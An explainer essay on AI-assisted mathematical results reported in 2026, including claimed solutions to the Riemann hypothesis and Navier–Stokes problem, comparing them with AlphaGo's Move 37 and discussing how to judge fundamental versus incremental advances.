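# Can AI systems make genuine mathematical breakthroughs? Move 37, the Millennium Prize Problems and how to judge AI-assisted research

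## What is an open problem, and how does an AI system attack one?

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered. Some interest a dozen specialists and last a few months, while others stand for a century and people build whole fields around them. For most of the computer age, machines helped mainly by calculating, while people supplied the ideas and arguments. In 2026, AI systems built on language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) answered several questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Two of these came from the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize on each.

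Mathematicians disagree about what to make of this. The usual comparison is with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Whether AI has done something similar in mathematics depends on what the machines contributed in each case, and understanding that requires a few terms.

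### Conjecture, counterexample and proof

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe or propose but have not proved. Around 1640 Pierre de Fermat studied the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. They are 2¹+1, 2²+1, 2⁴+1, 2⁸+1 and 2¹⁶+1, with the exponent doubling each time, and all five are prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves). Fermat conjectured that every later number in the sequence is also prime.

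It fails at the next step. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 2³²+1, which is 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417. This is a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general statement. Anyone can check it with a pencil. Finding it takes more work, and how much depends on what the searcher knows. Someone who tried the primes in order would reach 641 on the 116th attempt. Euler later proved that any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 64, which makes 641 the fifth prime worth trying.

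A proof is an argument that derives a statement from things mathematicians already accept and leaves no case out. One example is the proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Every odd number is twice some whole number plus one, so the two numbers can be written as 2a+1 and 2b+1. Their sum is 2a+2b+2, or 2(a+b+1), which is even whatever a and b are. This proves the claim for every pair, which checking pairs one at a time could never do because there are infinitely many.

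A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, but no number of examples can prove one that covers infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, concerns the infinitely many points where the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is that all the non-obvious ones lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of the company's model Claude raised the share of these zeros that provably lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. This was a big jump in a number that experts had been pushing up for decades, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Even a share of 100%, in the statistical sense, would not be enough, because it would leave room for a few zeros off the line, and one of those would disprove the hypothesis.

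Counterexamples aren't always short, either. As Smithsonian magazine explained, the Navier–Stokes problem, also on the list, is essentially a yes-or-no question that can be settled either by proving that the equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions or by finding one situation where they don't. The situation that AI agents found in September 2026 is a particular swirling flow. A flow can't be checked by multiplying two numbers, so the counterexample needed its own long proof that the flow obeys the equations and breaks down.

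### The seven Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced the list in Paris on 24 May 2000. Its page *The Millennium Prize Problems* describes how the institute's scientific advisory board consulted leading experts and looked for classic questions that had resisted solution for many years. The rough versions below simplify the wording of that page, MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* (an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia) and Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (an explainer for general readers).

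| Problem | The question in plain words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, is that space a three-dimensional sphere? | Grigori Perelman proved that it is, in 2002–2003 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Do the equations for flowing water and air always have smooth solutions, or can the speed grow without limit in a finite time? | AI agents at OpenAI settled it in September 2026: the speed can |
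| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the non-obvious zeros of the zeta function, which are tied to how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on one line? | Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, settled it in November 2026: they do |
| P versus NP | If a solution is easy to check, is it also easy to find? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | In shapes that algebraic equations define, do certain features always come from smaller shapes that such equations also define? | Open |
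| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | For a certain kind of cubic equation, does the behaviour of a related function at one point reveal how plentiful the solutions in fractions are? | Open |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Can mathematicians rigorously construct the type of quantum theory that physicists use for elementary particles, and does its lightest particle have a mass above zero? | Open, though AI has done the construction |

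The last column gives the state of the mathematics, which is ahead of the prizes. Clay has awarded only one, to Perelman in 2010, and he turned it down. Under the institute's rules, a solution must first appear in a suitable publication, wait two years and win general acceptance, so MathWorld shows both of the 2026 results as "active" on Clay's list. MathWorld calls the Riemann hypothesis solved but labels the Navier–Stokes result a "proposed solution". That seems too cautious, because the Navier–Stokes result has a formal proof, meaning one that a computer has checked down to the axioms, and the mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists it among completed formalizations next to Fermat's Last Theorem.

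There has also been progress on two of the four open problems. OpenAI's models produced a construction for the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, and a committee of physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross examined it. In late November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the construction had passed their tests. The second half, the claim about the lightest particle, remains unproved.

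The progress near P versus NP is less direct. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the question. The result means that a formula called the permanent needs vastly more additions and multiplications than the determinant, its close relative from linear algebra. Researchers have regarded VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Proving it does not settle P versus NP, and nobody has published a solution to that problem. Five days later the reporters Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, described talk of results too dangerous to publish. The rumours attracted interest because a fast general method for solving NP problems could break the encryption that protects bank transactions.

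There is no comparable news on the Hodge and Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures. MathWorld listed both as unsolved in late November, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, discusses new results only on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

### How the AI systems work

The core of such a system is a language model. Developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. They then train it further on problems whose answers they can check, rewarding correct attempts. After enough of this training, the model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It tries one approach, and if that leads to a contradiction, it goes back and tries another.

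A model following a single chain of reasoning can commit early to a bad idea and keep working only on that. So for hard problems, developers run the model as an agent, a copy that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps, and they often run a great many agents at once. The agents can search the literature and run code, which is useful for testing a hunch on small cases before anyone tries to prove it.

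OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes one such run. The official problem comes in four versions. Proving A or B would show that solutions stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI's staff gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents, so nobody had to guess which way the answer would go. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Other groups worked on the remaining open Millennium problems and on some questions the staff considered easier.

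Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to answer one of the easier questions, whether a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction) and no outside force acting on it can also break down. Because of this result, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They took agents off the other Millennium problems, added the result to the agents' instructions, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group, and used those ideas to guide further work. About 88 hours after the first launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof.

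The agents sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, the length of a short novel, so nearly all the text was reasoning and tool use rather than conversation. Very little of it can have ended up in the proof. The whole effort took about 300 billion tokens, so more than half were used on other problems. The software developer Willison (2026) estimates that the total would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A large company can afford to try many routes and abandon most of them much more easily than a university department can.

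Language models write wrong proofs as fluently as right ones, and an early error invalidates every later step that depends on it. Many systems therefore assign some agents to look for errors in what the others have written, and only arguments that pass this review go forward. OpenAI's account doesn't mention dedicated critics, but it describes a much stricter check at the end, in which another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours turning the finished argument into a formal proof.

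Not every attempt involves thousands of agents. Anthropic's result on the zeros of the zeta function began when an employee told Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found the improved bound instead, a fairly typical outcome in research. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent most of a year on problems close to Navier–Stokes with the help of several models. All of these systems start from what people have already written. Quanta Magazine reported that both the OpenAI run and the Buckmaster–Alpöge project relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had developed over several years.

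### What a Lean check establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people, or AI models, can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. The fact about odd numbers looks like this:

`theorem odd_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := hm.add_odd hn`

The part before the `:=` is the statement that the sum of two odd whole numbers, m and n, is even, and the part after it is the proof. This proof is a few characters long because it cites a fact from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, by Hales's count, that any new proof can build on.

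When Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms of mathematics by valid steps, provided that the checking software works. Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that users guard against bugs by running several independent checkers. Lean does not check that the formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement to check that.

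Until recently, formal proofs were rare because they took so much work to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. Hales notes that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

When the proof is left to the computer, the remaining difficulty is getting the statement right, which is much harder for some problems than for others. For the Riemann hypothesis it was easy. Mathlib already contained a version that experts had vetted, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that two independent tools matched it exactly to what Alpöge's 17 million lines prove. Yang–Mills was harder because it is difficult even to define a Yang–Mills theory in Lean. Douglas and colleagues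 called the formal theorem OpenAI first offered "a bit too weak" to show that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory at all, and the committee had to write stronger tests of its own.

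## What was Move 37, and how far does the comparison with mathematics hold?

A proof can pass every check in Lean without containing a new idea. Move 37 was a single move in a game of Go, and people who ask whether AI has had its Move 37 in mathematics are usually asking whether it has produced a new idea.

### The match in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was the favourite when he played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, in March 2016. Professionals who had studied the games AlphaGo played the previous October gave it a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game, according to *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a University of Toronto interview with the AlphaGo researcher Chris Maddison.

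AlphaGo won the first game. In the second, on 10 March, it played black, and its move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common in Go, but Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. Traditional teaching advised against playing that high because it lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise". Some observers suspected a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Lee had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but he changed his mind when he saw the move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says on Google DeepMind's page about the program.

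Lee resigned after 211 moves. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Commentators at the time also pointed to Lee's own play. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game and then played a few slack moves. In comments that Hassabis (2016) collected during the match in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, another professional, Yoo Changhyuk, blamed mistakes Lee made when he was short of time. Maddison said it is generally hard to tell which moves in a game of Go are decisive.

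Better evidence that the move was good came from KataGo, a later and stronger program. In AI Sensei's analysis, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's preferred line was to make one other exchange first and then play the same move.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Lee won game four with move 78, which professionals nicknamed "God's Touch". AlphaGo replied with a mistake and never recovered. After the match, Google said that Move 37 and move 78 each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Text from the AlphaGo documentary on Google Arts & Culture makes the stronger claim that no experienced human would ever have played Move 37. That's hard to believe, because Lee found a move with the same odds three days later.

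### How AlphaGo arrived at the move

The figure of 1 in 10,000 came from AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using about 30 million moves from games between strong amateurs. The figure is therefore a model's estimate of how often a strong player would choose that point, not a count from real games. The network had learned that people avoid moves like this one. With about 325 points empty, a person choosing at random would have picked it about 30 times as often as the network predicted.

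If AlphaGo had only imitated people, it would almost never have played the move. But DeepMind also had versions of the network play each other many thousands of times, and reinforced the choices that led to wins. DeepMind then used these games to train a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win. That estimate doesn't depend on whether a person would have played the moves that led to the position.

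A tree search then combined the two networks. The search looks ahead by trying a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, over and over. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is how often the search has passed through the current position, n is how often it has tried this move from there, and c is a constant. Q is the average result of those tries, estimated partly by the value network and partly by playing the game out quickly to the end. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that people are likely to play and for moves the search has rarely tried.

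Suppose c is 5 and the search has passed through a position 100,000 times without trying a particular 1-in-10,000 move. The bonus for that move is about 0.16. A popular move with a probability of 30%, which the search has tried 30,000 times, gets a bonus of only 0.016. If the position is roughly even, that difference is enough for the search to try the neglected move. After a hundred tries, the move's bonus is below 0.002, and the search keeps returning to it only if the results are good. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

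These numbers are invented, but something similar must have happened in game two. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move needed a very high Q to make up for its tiny P. The search also involves some random sampling, so the same program might have played a different move on another run. Redmond's account, which he got from DeepMind's programmers, fits this. He says the move lay at the edge of the search until analysis of what would follow moved it to the top.

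In these terms, Move 37 was surprising because P was very low and Q was very high. A low P alone is common, since every position offers plenty of moves that no expert would make, and nearly all of them are bad. Move 78 also had a low P, and AlphaGo's search probably explored it too little, though Maddison said just after the match that the team didn't yet know which weakness had made AlphaGo lose the game.

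### What the label claims about mathematics

Within days of the match, Google suggested that similar technology could find solutions in other fields that people don't see. In March 2026 Hassabis applied the label to mathematics, saying that DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. People who use the label this way can mean that a result was unlikely to come from an expert, that it was good, that events proved it right, that the machine didn't copy it from people, or that people went on to learn from it, though a result may meet only some of these criteria.

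Improbability is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a policy network for mathematicians. A language model trained only to predict human writing could serve as a rough one, but a mathematician can word the same idea in countless ways, so its probability is much harder to estimate than that of a move in Go. The best substitute is to look at what experts expected and what they were working on. Most expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so the answer itself didn't surprise them. For Navier–Stokes, the agents used an approach that very few people were pursuing. Buckmaster, who was one of them, knew of almost nobody else. But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the two mathematicians in Madrid, had pioneered it years earlier, so a choice that was unlikely for most experts was obvious to them.

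A machine's success is easier to confirm in mathematics than in Go. AlphaGo's win was weak evidence that Move 37 was good, since the game had 211 moves, and a stronger program was needed to judge the move more reliably. A Lean check immediately establishes that a proof is correct. But correctness is only part of what makes a proof good. A Go move is good only insofar as it helps to win, whereas mathematicians can agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about how much it matters.

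AlphaGo began with human games and then departed from them. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from completely random play, without human games, and according to Hassabis became arguably the strongest player in history. Nothing like this has happened with the famous mathematical problems, where the models all started from the human literature.

Requiring every ingredient to be new would be too strict. AlphaGo's shoulder hit was a standard technique played one line higher than usual, and human mathematicians also build on the literature. A result should be judged by how much the machine added to what it found in the literature, which varies from case to case.

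### What Go players learned from the machines

Professionals began to rethink their game almost immediately. Kim Seongryong, a Korean commentator, felt that his play had improved within the week of the match. A year later, in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) described players of all levels trying new moves and re-examining centuries of inherited knowledge. This was DeepMind's account, but independent researchers have since measured the effect.

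Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they compared the player's chance of winning with the chance that KataGo's preferred move would have given. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

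Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game, and doing so hurt their chances of winning less than it had before. Before AlphaGo, the first move outside known sequences gave a player a chance of winning about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves did. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by about 0.6 points. Such small gains add up, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

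The researchers tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice and found a similar improvement in the rest. They also found it between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games had left every sequence on record. Players could still have picked up general habits from the programs without knowing the reasons for them. And because the researchers used KataGo to grade the moves, players who had merely learned to favour the same kinds of moves would score better. Those moves are probably good ones, since KataGo is far stronger than any human. The study doesn't establish that trying new moves caused the better play.

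The timing of the improvement matters more for mathematics. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. AlphaGo had shown people only its moves. The open-source program Leela Zero came out in October 2017, and other programs and teaching tools followed. These let players see the estimated chance of winning in any position and how the program would answer each alternative.

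Professionals hardly improved in the 19 months after the match with Lee. They improved markedly once they had the open programs, mostly in the first 50 moves, while their play between moves 51 and 140 stayed about the same. Part of this could be delay, since players needed time to absorb AlphaGo's games. But professionals who were doing military service and had no access to the programs didn't improve at all, which suggests that access made the difference. (They may also have practised less.)

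Mathematics now has examples of both situations. The Riemann hypothesis is that the non-obvious zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which all lie inside a certain strip, are on the strip's middle line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that they keep some fixed distance from the strip's edges. AI proved the weaker claim in 2026, and human experts had unpacked the proof by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

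The proof of the full hypothesis had no readable version when it came out in November. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians were in roughly the same position as Go players in 2016, who saw a move without an explanation. Unlike those players, mathematicians have every step of the argument, but the Lean file that contains it is 17 million lines long.

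### Where mathematics differs from a game

Four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) published *After Math*, which challenges the whole comparison with games. They start from the common advice that mathematicians should do what chess and Go players did and keep playing. They see some sense in this, because playing is part of the point of a game, and a person can play a fine game of Go and lose. (This wasn't enough for Lee, who retired in 2019, saying that AI had become "an entity that cannot be defeated".) But they think mathematicians who accept the advice concede too much. Go has fixed rules and a fixed aim, whereas mathematicians also decide which questions to ask, invent concepts and connect distant areas, and they want proofs that they can understand and use. On this view, OpenAI's answer becomes a solution only when people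 can follow it.

Hassabis makes a similar distinction. He regards Move 37 as a glimpse of creativity, but says that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

This is a reasonable standard for invention, but AlphaGo didn't meet it either, so we can't use it to decide whether mathematics has had a Move 37. Mathematicians also give their highest honours for answering other people's questions, as with Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Once someone has written a statement in Lean, finding a proof is a lot like a game, with axioms for rules and a program that checks the proof. DeepMind has already treated it as one with AlphaProof, which combines language models with the search and self-improvement methods that came out of AlphaGo. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this leaves out much of what mathematicians do, but something surprising could still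 happen in the part it covers.

A more awkward difference is that an unfinished proof has no score like the one AlphaGo's value network gave unfinished games. Every game of Go ends with a winner, so DeepMind could generate as many results as it liked and train the network on them. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo was confident of winning by the middle of game two, while the American Go E-Journal noted that professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. In mathematics, an approach can look promising for months and then turn out to have a gap that nobody can fill. OpenAI's staff supplied some of this judgement themselves when they decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, whereas nobody told AlphaGo which part of the board looked promising.

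### Deep Blue and the question of who is stronger

Buckmaster made the comparison with an older match. "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," he wrote in September 2026, in a statement that De Toffoli and Duede quote. IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* recounts that Deep Blue lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch a year later by 3.5 to 2.5, examining 200 million positions per second. The computer judged those positions using chess knowledge that people had programmed into it. AlphaGo was far more selective about which positions it searched. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

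People remember Deep Blue because it beat the champion, and AlphaGo at least partly because of one strange move. Buckmaster was talking about power and its consequences. A mathematician and a language model could now do in a month what he and Alpöge had done, and he wanted the profession to think about how it trains students, assigns credit and decides which problems deserve years of someone's life. The Deep Blue comparison fits this quite well, except that Kasparov was playing against the machine and Buckmaster was working with it.

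In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and broadcaster Kit Yates (2026) argues that the proof might be mathematics' Move 37 moment. His reasons are that the problem had been a landmark for every living mathematician, that hundreds of results depended on it, and that producing proofs may soon stop being the bottleneck in mathematics. He expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour of all.

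That is a claim about who is stronger, and Kasparov's match is the fitting comparison. To call the Riemann proof a Move 37 in the narrower sense, someone would have to point to a step that experts would have dismissed but that turned out to be right. There may well be one in the 17 million lines, but nobody had identified it when Yates wrote, a week after the announcement. The quasi-Riemann proof is a better place to look for such a step, because experts have already analysed it in detail.

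## What separates a fundamental advance from incremental progress?

Mathematicians look for more than an unexpected step when they call a result a breakthrough. A fundamental advance either settles a central question or supplies an idea that changes what mathematicians can do in a field. Incremental progress improves a known bound or extends a known method without doing either. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a paper on AI and formal mathematics, states that novelty, significance and the human contribution all need evidence beyond a checked proof.

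### The tests people apply

The most obvious test is the importance of the question, meaning how central it is to its field and how much depends on the answer. Fame is only a rough guide to importance. In July 2026 AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known statement in algebra, for three or more dimensions. But Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

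People also ask how long a question had been open and how seriously anyone had tried to answer it. In December 2025 Google DeepMind gave its research agent Aletheia 700 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Many of them had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one question, from 1980, was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for Chinese high-school students. A 1981 paper had answered another in passing, apparently without its authors noticing.

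A method is novel if the field didn't have it before, and it has reach if people can use it on other problems. A method can have reach even if the paper that introduced it contains a mistake. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao recalls that he and Ben Green used a construction from a retracted paper on prime gaps to prove that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of any length. The error that led to the retraction was unrelated to the construction. Another test is how much a proof explains, since a person can be certain that a statement is true without seeing why.

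AI-assisted research can also be judged by the AI's autonomy, the share of the work done by the AI rather than by people. This work includes choosing the problem and the approach, finding the key idea, and checking the result. Autonomy measures the AI's contribution but doesn't affect how important a theorem is.

One result can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Experts can judge a question's importance before anyone answers it, but they need to see the proof to judge its novelty or what it explains. The proof's reach depends on what other people do with it, and that can take years.

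### Gaps between primes

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 17 and 19 do. Primes get sparser as they get larger. The average gap between consecutive primes is about 14 near a million and about 230 near 10¹⁰⁰. Until 2013, nobody had proved even that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other.

Mathematicians approach the problem with lists of offsets. The list 0, 2, 6, for example, gives the numbers n, n+2 and n+6 for each n. If at least two of these are prime for infinitely many n, then infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 6 apart. Some lists are useless, such as 0, 2, 4, because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. Longer lists make it easier to show that two of the numbers are prime, but they are also wider, so they give a weaker bound.

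In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım developed a way to weight the positions n so that promising ones count for more. If the weighted average number of primes on the list is above one, some positions must have at least two. Their method gave a bound of 16, but only under an unproved conjecture about how evenly the primes are spread. With only what mathematicians had proved about the spread, the method fell just short.

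Yitang Zhang got past this in 2013 and proved a bound of 70 million, mostly with known tools. A smoothed version of the weights was crucial, and it had been online since February 2006, more than six years before Zhang thought of using it, according to *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (2014). The Chinese technology reporter 梦晨 (2026), recounting a post by Tao in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, writes that Zhang also rediscovered an observation by Pintz and Yoichi Motohashi and borrowed from older work that had gone out of fashion. Granville (2014), in *Primes in intervals of bounded length*, identifies Zhang's main new contribution as an estimate for how primes are spread among arithmetic progressions (sequences with a constant step, such as 3, 13, 23).

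Others soon lowered the bound. *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (Polymath, 2014), by a large online collaboration, lists the successive bounds, down to 246.

| Step | Offsets on the list | Bound on the gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | There was no bound before |
| Polymath project, 2013 | 632 | 4,680 | About 15,000-fold |
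| James Maynard, November 2013 | 105 | 600 | 7.8-fold |
| Polymath project, 2014 | 50 | 246 | 2.4-fold |

Zhang's step was fundamental because it established a finite bound where there had been none, so the improvement can't be expressed as a ratio. The first Polymath project then reduced the bound by the largest factor, but this was unusually good incremental progress. Its stated aims were to understand Zhang's argument and then get the best bound out of it, and it did so in about two months.

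Maynard reduced the bound less than eightfold, but he used a new way of setting the weights that treats each number on the list separately. Granville calls this a "substantially easier method". It doesn't need Zhang's new estimate, and it shows that clusters of three, four or any chosen number of primes keep turning up within a fixed distance, which nobody had proved before. Tao, who found the same idea independently, considers the method now standard in advanced number theory courses, according to 梦晨. Zhang's advance was fundamental because it settled a central question, and Maynard's because it gave the field a better tool. Progress was incremental again when the second Polymath project generalised Maynard's weights and ran two weeks of computation to lower the bound to 246.

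The record stayed there for 12 years. In August 2026, Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes* by shortening the list from 50 offsets to 49. She had worked on the problem for two years without AI. Within days, AI companies announced bounds of 212, 188 and 186. Weijie Su of OpenAI, who obtained the bound of 186, said in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) that it wasn't a major mathematical breakthrough, and that going from 188 to 186 took the most work. Su's result uses the same type of weights as Maynard's. These weights are known to be unable to distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, so even if mathematicians assume a very strong conjecture about how the primes are spread, the bound only comes down to 6.

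Tao imagined what would have happened if today's AI companies had existed in 2005. In his story, they lower the bound on gaps between primes to the low hundreds within a month, then lose interest without publishing any readable papers. Other mathematicians decide the problem is no longer worth working on. Someone eventually extracts Maynard's idea from hundreds of pages of output but keeps it secret for fear of starting another race. The bound ends up close to the one mathematicians actually reached, but the field doesn't get its best new tool. This is only a thought experiment, and experts did unpack AI's quasi-Riemann proof within weeks, but it is a good argument against judging progress by the bound.

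There is no obvious way to say whether Zhang or Maynard achieved more, and Tao's 2007 essay gives a general reason. He lists 21 things that "good mathematics" can mean, from solving a major problem to good taste, elegance and teaching, and argues that they have no natural ranking. But he thinks good work of one type tends to lead to good work of other types. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers also contains evenly spaced runs of any length. Endre Szemerédi's proof was very hard to follow, but one lemma in it gave mathematicians a new way to think about enormous networks, and they have since used it in several other fields. People recognise this type of value mostly in hindsight, which makes recent results hard to grade.

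### Is joining known ideas enough?

Zhang's reliance on known tools matters for AI because a common criticism of language models is that they only recombine what people have written. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who wrote *The Creative Mind*, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within the rules of an established style of thinking. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can think of things they couldn't have thought of before. Geometers did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

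Move 37 was exploratory because it didn't change the rules of Go. The Polymath projects were mostly exploratory too. Zhang's proof combined existing tools and pushed one of them further than anyone had before. Maynard's work is harder to classify because he dropped a habit that others had followed when setting the weights. That is transformational if the habit counts as a rule of the field, and exploratory if it doesn't. Boden's categories help describe where an idea came from, but they don't measure how much it achieved.

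Joining known ideas can be a fundamental advance. In the 1970s Hillel Furstenberg translated Szemerédi's theorem into ergodic theory, the study of how systems that change over time return close to earlier states. Both subjects already existed, but the translation gave a new proof of the theorem and then many further theorems. Tao wrote in 2007 that many of these still had no elementary proof.

This weakens one argument about the limits of AI. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) compares mathematics to a mine in which results are diamonds, proofs are the tunnels to them and the AI is the miner. In this comparison, unexpected definitions and viewpoints may lie outside the mine. Liu describes a similar belief among some mathematicians that AI can never leave the "convex hull" of its training data, which is roughly everything people could reach by combining what is already there. They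 may be right about new definitions. But Zhang's theorem was probably inside the hull in 2012, along with many other results nobody had found, so an AI confined to the hull could still make fundamental advances.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. For a language model, even the weaker kind is hard to confirm. Four of Aletheia's correct answers to Erdős questions matched solutions that people later found in the literature. Feng and colleagues searched the logs and saw no sign that the agent had looked them up, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

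### Grading AI results

The same DeepMind paper, from early 2026, proposes a grading scheme modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. It rates autonomy and significance on separate scales. On the autonomy scale, H means that people produced the core mathematics, C means that people and AI both made essential contributions, and A means that AI produced the core without essential human intervention. The significance scale has five levels.

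| Level | Standard | DeepMind's grades for its own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | A: several Erdős questions |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but too slight for a professional paper | A: one Erdős question |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a respectable research journal | A: one paper; C: two; H: two |
| 3, major advance | Published in one of the top five general journals | None |
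| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones. The researchers made it this broad to avoid ranking their human colleagues, and they warn readers not to take an A2 as a sign that AI has matched human mathematicians. Level 3 relies on journals, which is awkward for AI results because review often takes more than a year and companies have released important proofs without submitting them to a journal.

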